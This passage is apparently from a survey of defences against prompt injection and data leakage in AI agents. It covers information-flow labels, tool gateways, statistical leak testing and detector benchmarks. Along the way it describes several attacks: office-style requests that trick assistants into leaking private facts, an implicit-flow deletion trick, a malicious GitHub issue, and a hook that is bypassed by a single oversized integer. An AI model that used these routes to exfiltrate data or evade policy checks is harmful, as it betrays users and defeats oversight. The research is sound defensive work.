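Of the 949 attacks in the single-request test, the label checks stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded, but they lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. Planning before reading anything had already blocked nearly all the attacks. The labels may help more elsewhere, since *SPA* acknowledges that these attacks barely test delayed flows. In the multi-request test with checks on, two of the attacks recorded as successful were scoring errors, because SPA had rejected the plans.

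SPA loses so much utility partly because it never revises a rejected plan. This stops an attacker from using rejections to find a plan that passes, but also means that an uncompromised planner cannot correct a mistake. When FIDES blocks a call, it informs the planner, which can then try something else.

SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, which would block the kind of malicious companion tool that Li, Cui and colleagues studied. The planner then describes the tools it needs, and the software looks for installed tools that match. In the single-request test, this matching failed about three quarters of the time, and the agent completed only 14% of tasks even without label checks.

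GAAP, by Stanley and colleagues, protects only confidentiality. It guarantees that private data reaches only recipients the user has approved, even if an attacker controls the model. It does not classify text as trustworthy or untrustworthy. The user stores private facts under names such as "passport number" and refers to them by name in requests. Before a tool call sends a fact to a new recipient, the software prompts the user for approval and saves the decision.

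GAAP also logs what each recipient has learned. Suppose the assistant gives Leila's passport number to an airline, and Leila later asks the assistant to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, so GAAP labels it as possibly containing the number and asks Leila before sending it. If the user refuses a disclosure, the plan continues with an error value that carries the same label, so that an outsider can't learn anything from the refusal.

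In 20 tasks with seven kinds of attack, GAAP disclosed nothing without permission. Two alternatives that rely on a model to judge tool calls or write a policy each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. GAAP's utility was about the same as an unprotected agent's on AgentDojo and 10% lower on AgentDyn, assuming that the user approved every disclosure.

GAAP raised the cost of running both benchmarks from $28.25 to $80.78 and the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds, mainly because the planner wrote out branches that the agent never used. Remembering earlier decisions reduced requests to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. GAAP does not stop attacks that disclose no private data, such as one that makes the assistant book the wrong flight.

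### Checks between the agent and its tools

An outsider may be able to get private data from an assistant without a hidden instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that look like ordinary office work. In one, the outsider asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, and the assistant adds private facts. In another, the outsider gives the assistant a list of true and invented claims about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. This creates an implicit flow, in which the outsider learns which claims are true from the entries that remain, although the assistant has written nothing private. In a third, the outsider makes the request by email but has the assistant put the answer in a shared document.

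The researchers first tried these attacks on an assistant with detailed instructions to obtain consent before sharing anything. It leaked 44% to 76% of the private items, because it often didn't recognise that it was sharing information. Their own system, FLOWSEAL, instead relies on separate software that intercepts every outgoing tool call, identifies the recipient and checks which protected records the assistant has read. If the recipient is unknown, the software sends those records and the proposed output to another language model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". Leakage from the three attacks fell to between 0.5% and 2.3%.

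Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly classifies an output as safe. The software guarantees that the check takes place, but the result depends on a language model. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that always allowed the output, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of items. With a rule that always blocked it, the assistant completed none of its ordinary tasks.

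FLOWSEAL added about two cents to the cost of a run and 37% to the measured running time. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%, but these tasks did not involve sharing private information. In another test, where the requests were legitimate and the data's owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL shared only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, partly because the assistant asked for consent less often.

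In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the language model only proposes a tool call. Ordinary code then checks the labels and cancels the call if it breaks a policy, so enforcement is outside the model in both systems. Shim and colleagues misdescribe this design when they write that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks.

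FLOWSEAL did not test FIDES, so it is unknown how well FIDES would resist these attacks. With correct labels, the permitted-flow policy would catch private facts being written to a document that an outsider can read. The deletion attack is harder to stop because FIDES does not guarantee protection against implicit flows. The trusted-action policy might still block the deletions if the planner had read the outsider's request as untrusted text.

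Developers can also put the checks in a gateway, a program that relays all calls between an agent and its tools. This requires no change to the agent's planner. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a gateway called SAMOS that gives each tool a high or low label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to. The gateway tracks the confidentiality of the session and blocks calls that break its rules.

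Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack, in which a public bug report led an agent to publish personal information from a private project. SAMOS blocks the attack by stopping the agent from opening a private project after it has read the public report. This rule is stricter than necessary, because it also stops an agent that would read the private project without publishing anything. The only evidence is this case study, with no benchmark results or measurements of overhead.

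The case also shows that one label per tool is too coarse, since the same GitHub tool reads both public and private projects. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it report how confidential each result is.

### Who assigns the labels

All these guarantees depend on somebody providing correct labels and policies. Some labels are easy to derive, because an email lists its sender and recipients, and a code-hosting service records whether a project is public. Other labels take manual work. For every tool on its gateway, Microsoft requires a description of the result's format, a function that computes the result's labels, and a policy.

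Microsoft suggests reducing this work by using the hints that many MCP tools already provide. For example, the software could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, and label anything from the open web as untrusted. Stanley and colleagues report that annotating a server for GAAP takes minutes, and they envisage a public library of annotations that anyone can inspect.

A missing label does less damage than a wrong one if the software assumes the worst. For a server without annotations, GAAP assumes that any private data the server has received may appear in its later results. This causes more approval requests but no silent leak. But if a tool wrongly labels a stranger's text as trusted, the text enters the planner's context and every later check passes.

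The benchmark results give little evidence about the risk of wrong labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels were bound to cover every attack in the benchmark. The tests show that enforcement works when the labels are right. *SPA* likewise treats policies as trusted and leaves the effect of errors in them to future work.

### Tracking influence more finely

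Another way to reduce blocked actions is to label a model's reply by only the inputs that influenced it, rather than the entire context. Costa and colleagues call this permissive propagation. If the context contains a stranger's newsletter and Ruth's booking request, but only the request affected the next call, the call could remain trusted.

The software has to estimate this influence. According to Kolluri and colleagues, RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, either examines the model's attention, which indicates how strongly each part of the input affects the output, or uses a language model to judge it. Either estimate can be wrong. If the software relied on such an estimate to relabel an existing reply, one mistake could make an attacker's text look trusted.

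The method by Siddiqui and colleagues is safer in this respect, because the regenerated reply can't copy text from a message the model didn't receive. The choice of messages can still leak some information, since it may depend on the contents of the ones left out. Hiding text in variables avoids the estimate, but it requires a planner that can work without seeing the text.

### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents. Developers can use FIDES to hide untrusted results in variables, read them with a quarantined model, and either block a call that breaks a policy or ask the user about it.

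GitHub's coding assistant Copilot CLI has a more limited, experimental version that users have to switch on. According to Microsoft, it keeps one label for the whole context, like the basic planner, and enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft has also open-sourced its labelling gateway and plans to propose a standard way to send labels over MCP.

GitHub's system for automated workflows removes untrusted content instead of hiding it in variables. A gateway rates each issue, comment or proposed change by its author's relationship to the project and by whether the project has accepted the content. GitHub says the gateway logs and removes anything rated below a chosen level before it reaches the model. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes this as a simplified layer on top of information-flow control and compares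 it to FIDES. The filter needs no quarantined model, but a high threshold also hides newcomers' genuine bug reports from the agent.

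## Testing for leakage across a boundary

Labels can be wrong and checks can be missing, so a company also needs to test the finished system. One test, based on the definition of noninterference, needs no labels. The tester runs the agent twice, changing only the protected input, and compares what arrives at the sink.

### From a definition to a test

The tester first names the source, the sink and the allowed flow. For Leila's calendar, the source is her appointment, the sink is anything Daniel can see, and the allowed flow is the time when she is busy. Strict noninterference would fail every assistant that passes on that time, so the test should change only what Daniel may not learn. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be two versions of the record, and *g*(*r*) the part of a record that the observer may learn. The requirement is then

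*g*(*r*₁) = *g*(*r*₂) implies Pr(*out* | *r*₁) = Pr(*out* | *r*₂)

where *out* is everything that reaches the sink. For example, Leila might have a medical appointment from 10 to 11 in one version and a job interview at the same time in the other. If Daniel's replies differ systematically between the two, the reason for the appointment has influenced them.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the request, the tools and the stored memory. Comparing Leila's record with Ruth's would not work because the records differ in many ways. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues faced the same problem in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2015), when they tested simulated processors that track labels. Two randomly generated starting states almost never matched in their public parts, so the team generated one state and made the second by changing only its secrets.

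### Why one run cannot show interference

Suppose the assistant leaves Leila off a meeting invitation. It may have done so because it read about her resignation, or by mistake, and a tester can't tell which from a single run. Tschantz and colleagues prove more generally that any outputs a tester observes from outside could also have come from a system that ignored the protected input. A second run adds little evidence, because a language model can answer identical inputs differently. Repeated runs can make chance an implausible explanation, but they can't provide certainty.

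Tschantz and colleagues also prove that interference exists exactly when the protected input has a causal effect on the visible output with the other inputs held fixed. Testers can therefore look for interference with the methods of a drug trial. They randomly assign runs to the two versions of the protected input, treat both groups alike otherwise, and use enough runs that a misleading chance difference between the groups is unlikely.

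A permutation test measures how unlikely it is. If the protected record has no effect, it makes no difference which runs belong to which version, and shuffling the results between the groups should often produce a difference as large as the real one. For the results *y* of *n* runs and a statistic *s* that measures the difference between the groups,

*p* = (1/*n*!) Σ_π I[*s*(π(*y*)) ≥ *s*(*y*)]

The sum covers every reordering π of the results, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The p-value is the share of reorderings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test requires no assumption about how the system produces its outputs, so it suits language models.

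Tschantz and colleagues applied this method to the advertisements that Google shows to different visitors, and their work shows how such a test can fail when it uses too few browsers. An earlier study compared two control browsers with one test browser. With only three browsers, *p* can't fall below 1/3! ≈ 0.17, however clear the difference looks.

The choice of unit of analysis also matters. In 20 trials, two groups of browsers received identical treatment, so any significant difference was a false alarm. Each permutation test produced one false alarm across the 20 trials, about what a 5% threshold allows. A chi-squared test, which treated every advertisement as independent, produced 12. Advertisements in one browser tend to resemble each other, and so do decisions in one agent session. An agent test should therefore count each run with a fresh context as one result, rather than counting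 ten decisions from one run as ten results.

### A worked example

Suppose the company wants to know whether Leila's resignation affects what Daniel sees. Daniel asks the assistant to invite the team to a planning meeting in November, and the assistant checks the personnel database for leave. The tester prepares two copies of the company's data that differ only in whether the database contains the resignation. The assistant handles the request 20 times with each copy, in random order, always starting with an empty context and the same stored memory. Imagine these results:

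| Personnel database | Runs | Leila invited | Leila left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the resignation | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Without the resignation | 20 | 19 | 1 |

The assistant left Leila off 40% of the time with the resignation and 5% without it, a difference of 35 percentage points. For the permutation test, write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The probability that at least eight of the nine omissions would fall in the first group by chance is

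[C(20, 8) × C(20, 1) + C(20, 9)] / C(40, 9) = 2,687,360 / 273,438,880 ≈ 0.0098

A split this uneven in this direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time, or 2% counting both directions. This is good evidence that the resignation affects the invitations, although none of them mentions it.

The tester should also measure how much identical runs differ. Among the 190 possible pairs of runs without the resignation, 19 (10%) differ on whether to invite Leila. Among the 190 pairs with it, 96 (51%) differ. If the tester pairs each run from one copy with each run from the other, 164 of 400 pairs (41%) differ. The leak itself makes the assistant less consistent in this example, so a tester who measured background variation only with the resignation present would find that changing the record seemed to make less difference than repeating the run. The permutation test avoids this error because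 it compares how often each decision occurs with and without the resignation.

Forty runs can reliably detect only a large effect. If the assistant invited Leila in all 20 runs without the resignation, the tester would need at least five omissions in the 20 runs with it to get a one-sided p-value below 0.05. A leak that removed her in one run out of ten would produce that many omissions only about 4% of the time. A high p-value from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the boundary holds.

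### What it means to find no changes

Now suppose the tester runs 300 independent pairs and the decision never changes. If the true rate of changed decisions were *q*, this would happen with probability (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If *n* pairs of runs show no change, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of change is at most about 3/*n*. A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 pairs, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

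The bound applies only to the tested cases. If all 300 pairs used the request about the November meeting, they provide no evidence about the on-call rota. An attacker can also search for the request that works best, which may succeed more often than the average over ordinary requests. If a cache or memory carries information from one run to the next, the runs are not independent, so 300 of them may provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

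Tschantz and colleagues point out that their method can supply evidence against noninterference but can't establish it, which would require a proof within a theory of how the system works. A test can therefore complement a design like FIDES but can't replace its guarantee.

### Finding failures sooner

Hriţcu and colleagues deliberately put errors into the rules of their simulated processors and measured how long random tests took to find each one. Their processors were deterministic, so one pair of runs with different public results was enough to prove a leak. Agent tests need repeated runs, but much of the rest of the method also applies to agents.

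Their simplest tests were inefficient because most of the random programs crashed almost immediately, and the test had to discard 79% of the pairs. Better programs cut this to 4% and reduced the average time to find one error, a missing label on the result of an addition, from 83 seconds to under a millisecond. Similarly, a test run in which the assistant stops before it opens the calendar can't reveal a leak into the calendar, so a test report should state how many runs reached the sink.

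Starting the tests from varied states in the middle of a run also reduced the average time to find an error from 6.8 to 1.5 seconds. Comparing the public parts of intermediate states as well as the final result reduced it to 0.2 seconds. For an agent, this means comparing every tool call, message and memory write, and sometimes starting the test with the personnel file already in the context. However, a starting state that never occurs in real use can produce a misleading failure.

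When a test failed, their software kept removing parts of the test case as long as it still failed, which left a short example for a person to study. Someone testing an agent could likewise delete unrelated emails and tools, though checking each deletion would take several new runs.

### What each detection method misses

Paired runs show that information had an effect, but not which sentence or note carried it. Detectors look for traces of the source within a single run, and each kind misses different flows.

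| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Usual cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | Exact copies of a unique string | Facts copied without the marker, rewording, implicit flows | Few, if the string is random |
| Field matching | Known values and formats, such as card numbers | Rounded, reworded or encoded values, implicit flows | Unrelated values that match |
| Semantic similarity | Rewording | Small facts in long texts, facts rewritten many times, implicit flows | Texts on the same topic |
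| Model judge | Rewording and some inferences | Whatever the judge overlooks or never receives | Plausible but wrong inferences |
| Paired runs | Any effect on the recorded outputs, including implicit flows | Rare effects and untested inputs | Chance differences |

A single run can give strong evidence of a leak if the tester has planted a rare marker in the source. Tschantz and colleagues treat checking for a rare string as a permutation test whose comparison runs have, in effect, already happened. If the string appears in one of 10,000 outputs produced without the source, its appearance in a test run gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Among 397,361 advertisements, they found words such as "gay" or "lesbian" in only 30, but "NYC" or "New York" in 2,028, so the first group would be much better evidence of a flow. For the office assistant, a random string in Leila's file is a much better marker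 than the name "Leila".

A model may drop an odd-looking marker string but repeat the fact beside it, so a search for the marker misses the leak. Field matching would find Leila's salary written as "61,200" but miss "just over sixty thousand". In AgentLeak, markers and patterns together missed most of the leaks that a language model could recognise. Similarity measures and model judges find more of these, but they have no text to match when an invitation leaks information only by leaving out a name.

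### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a flow

NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, combines several of these methods. It examines an agent's log after the run, so it can report a leak but not stop one. It turns the log into a graph in which each point is a tool call and each arrow carries a label naming the original source. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the label with it and restores the label when a later session reads the note. NeuroTaint can therefore connect a report written on Thursday with a document the agent read on Monday.

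Reading a labelled note does not raise an alarm by itself. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink, follows the arrows back to the possible sources, and looks for their content in four stages:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source's text.
2. It measures how much text the source and the sink share, by the formula |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|). LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest series of elements that appears in both in the same order. A value of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
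3. It compares the embeddings of the two texts and usually counts a similarity of 0.60 or more as a match.
4. It divides a long source into short pieces and compares each one, because a single hidden sentence has little effect on the embedding of a whole web page.

If none of the four finds anything, NeuroTaint applies a removal test for implicit flows. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model's answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

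The removal test resembles a paired run, except that the agent does not run again. Instead, the judge predicts what another model would have done. This uses few tokens, an average of 457 per question, but a prediction can be wrong and does not measure the agent's ordinary variation. Removing one source at a time can also miss a flow when two sources contain the same information. If the personnel database and a memory note both mention Leila's resignation, either may be enough to keep her off the rota, so removing only one may change nothing.

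### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and counted a flow as detected if the detector flagged it in at least three runs. They tested a version of FIDES for comparison.

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
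|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: exact or near-exact copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow: implicit | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: other kinds | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow: ordinary cases | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow: similar topic, or facts the model already knew | 20 | 15 | 12 |

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of flows it flagged). Its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

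The last row of the table shows that NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 15 of the 20 hardest cases without a flow, including all 14 in which the output was only on a similar topic. An office assistant handles many documents about the same projects, so NeuroTaint could raise many such false alarms there.

The detector's precision may also be lower in practice because of how its similarity threshold was set. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If this means that scenarios without a flow had their own stricter threshold, the choice of threshold depended on already having the right answer.

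The benchmark labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, even if the agent did something else. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's F1 score fell to 0.678, mainly because recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models often stopped before reaching the sink. In those runs, the score counts a flow that never happened as one that NeuroTaint missed.

### Comparing a detector with an enforcement system

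The comparison with FIDES is only partly fair. NeuroTaint checks afterwards whether information flowed, whereas FIDES decides beforehand whether to allow an action, based on what a source may have influenced. Most of FIDES's 106 false alarms came from ordinary scenarios in which the agent used a source and then a sink with no flow between them. These alarms are mistakes for a detector but an expected result of cautious enforcement, and tests of FIDES measure the effect of that caution as unfinished tasks or requests for approval.

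Cai and colleagues say their version of FIDES in effect treats a path from source to sink as evidence of a flow. It leaves out much of what FIDES does, such as hiding untrusted text from the planner, which can prevent a flow from starting. It also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which may reflect a problem connecting it to those frameworks' tools. That would not explain the whole gap between the two tools' scores, because without those four frameworks the F1 scores would be 0.927 for NeuroTaint and 0.578 for FIDES.

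TaintBench gives some evidence that NeuroTaint detects more kinds of flow than a simple path rule does, but it doesn't measure whether NeuroTaint or FIDES protects users better. Cai and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. A fairer study would compare NeuroTaint with other detectors and count the improper flows that still occur while FIDES is running. NeuroTaint could help count these flows, particularly implicit ones.

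### Results that change with irrelevant details

A test result can also reflect a quirk of the test software rather than a property of the agent. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, November 2026) demonstrates this with 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, each of which offers an agent one malicious tool and two harmless ones. The researchers changed only the hash seed, a number that Python normally picks at random when a program starts. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server gave the same verdict in every case, but changing the seed altered up to 17% of the verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B.

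The seed affected the order of the tools, so the malicious tool was sometimes first and sometimes last. The overall attack success rate changed by at most five percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Sorting the tools by name made the order constant but did not remove its influence. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the names sorted and 29.5% with them reverse-sorted. The malicious tools' names all began with capital letters, which sort before lower-case ones.

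Bounite and Iklassov call the missing property decision noninterference, which applies the idea of noninterference to the test itself. Let *y*(*c*, *n*) be the verdict on case *c* when the irrelevant details of the run are *n*. The property requires *y*(*c*, *n*) and *y*(*c*, *n*′) to have the same distribution for every case *c* and any two sets of details *n* and *n*′.

They fix this by shuffling the tools separately for each case, using a recorded random key. The hash seed then changed no verdicts for any of the seven models they tried. Tool order still affects the results, but the tester can average over several keys and use the same keys for both groups in a comparison. With *K* matched keys, the tester computes the *K* differences and checks how often randomly reversing their signs gives a total at least as large. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴷ, or about 0.008 for eight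 keys. With eight keys, they found that one defence lowered the attack rate by 4.8 points. In single runs, the measured reduction had been 4.5 or 1.8 points, depending on the seed.

The outputs of hosted models vary even when the tester changes nothing. Identical runs gave different verdicts in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. A single pair of runs on such a service would therefore be weak evidence for or against a leak.

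The benchmark also counted failed runs as successful defences. In four runs, the model server rejected every request, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. Bounite and Iklassov mark such cases as inconclusive and also report how often the agent acted at all. One defence greatly reduced successful attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B, but in 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped, the agent had made no tool call. A leak test could similarly pass an assistant that does nothing.

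Model judges have a similar weakness. The researchers asked seven judges to allow, block or refer 98 proposed tool calls, and changed only the order of the evidence. Six judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the calls, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 7%. This matters for defences such as FLOWSEAL, which depend on a model's decision, especially if the person making the request can choose the order. Asking about three random orders and requiring the answers to agree reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% of calls to at most 2%, but left the judges with no decision on 5% to 65% of calls.

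### One policy at four interception points

A boundary can also fail because one route to a tool skips the check. In the memory service described earlier, searches checked which group an agent belonged to, but fetches by ID did not. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests for such gaps in Oathpost, Shaw's system for controlling agents' tool calls. Oathpost can intercept a call inside the agent's program, at a gateway to an MCP server, in a web proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four send the call to the same decision service, so a call should get the same answer at each point.

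Shaw sent 1,540 test cases through the four points and compared the decision, the reasons and the audit record with those from the check inside the program. All 1,865 comparisons matched. But in five cases the hook never called the decision service. Each contained an integer with a magnitude of 2⁵³ or more. The hook's code could not write out such a number, treated the input as too large and stopped.

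With strict settings, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. With the default settings, it neither blocked the call nor recorded a decision, so the coding agent's own permission rules applied. An agent could therefore avoid the policy by including one large number. Automatically generated test cases found this flaw, which Shaw's hand-written cases had missed.

The agreement does not cover the 77% of test cases that the hook could not carry, for example because they specified a network destination that the test set-up could not pass to it. Shaw reports these cases as untested, not as passes. Most of the gap came from the test set-up rather than the hook, so better tests could close most of it. At the MCP gateway, though, destinations can also be missing in actual use. If the operator has not configured them for its tools, a rule that limits where data may go does not apply, and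 the gateway allows the call.

Comparing decisions alone would also have missed many faults. Shaw removed the arguments from calls before sending them to the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same because the current policy did not depend on those arguments. Only comparing the original call with the recorded request revealed the fault. If a company later added a rule about recipients, the decision service could not apply it because it would not receive that information.

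To measure how sensitive the tests were, Shaw also made 149 small changes to the code at the interception points. The tests detected 76. Some of the other 73 changes had no effect on behaviour, but others exposed gaps in the tests. For example, no test failed when Shaw removed the field that records on whose authority an agent acts. The study covers one system, tested by its own author, so the results are weak evidence about other products, but the method would work on any system with several routes to the same tool.

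### A test procedure

A complete test records every channel through which the protected information could reach someone, including those that carry no readable text.

| Channel | What to record |
|---|---|
| Final answers | The text each recipient gets, including links and images |
| Tool calls | Names, arguments, order, and expected calls that never came |
| Messages and hand-offs | The full text or model cache that each agent receives |
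| Memory and files | Every write, summary, saved procedure and deletion |
| Shared caches | Whether a different user receives a stored answer or a faster reply |
| Timing and network traffic | Start and finish times, message sizes and sites contacted |
| Logs and screenshots | What they contain and who can open them |

The office assistant's operator could then proceed as follows.

1. **State the rule.** Name the protected fact, the people who may not learn it, and what they may learn instead. For integrity, name the decision that the source may not influence. For scope, name the users or tasks to which a stored rule applies.
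2. **Build the pairs.** Copy the entire environment and change the protected fact everywhere it occurs, including in old notes and summaries. Keep the allowed information identical. Put a random marker in the source for some of the tests, but run others without it in case the marker changes the agent's behaviour.
3. **Control irrelevant details.** Use the same model version and the same set of tool orders for both versions. Reset caches and memory between runs unless the test is about them, and run the two versions in random order.
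4. **Measure identical runs.** Repeat each version without changes. Split runs of one version into two groups and apply the planned statistical test, which should rarely find a difference.
5. **Plan the analysis.** Choose the number of runs and the statistic for each channel before seeing the results. Testing many channels makes a chance finding more likely, and a simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With seven channels, 0.05 becomes about 0.007.
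6. **Test every route.** Send the same request through each interface, gateway and hook, and compare the original call with what the check received. Report runs that failed, never reached the sink or could not use a route as untested.
7. **Compare all the channels.** Use markers, field matching, similarity and a model judge to locate copied content, and paired runs to find implicit flows. Treat response times as outputs too, comparing their distributions as in the cache-timing tests.
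8. **Continue into later sessions.** Keep the stored state from each version, start new sessions for Ruth, Daniel and Leila, and give them identical requests. Some should be unrelated to the protected fact, and some should resemble the request that created a note. Repeat this after several sessions of ordinary work, and again after deleting the original record, to find influence that survives in summaries or saved code.
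9. **Plant known leaks.** Switch off an ownership check, or have a worker copy one private field into its report, and see how often the tests notice. If they miss a planted leak, a clean result on that channel means little.
10. **Reduce and repeat.** Cut each failure down to the smallest case that still leaks and add it to a permanent set of tests. Run the set again whenever the model, a tool or the framework changes, since an update can alter what a worker or a later session receives.
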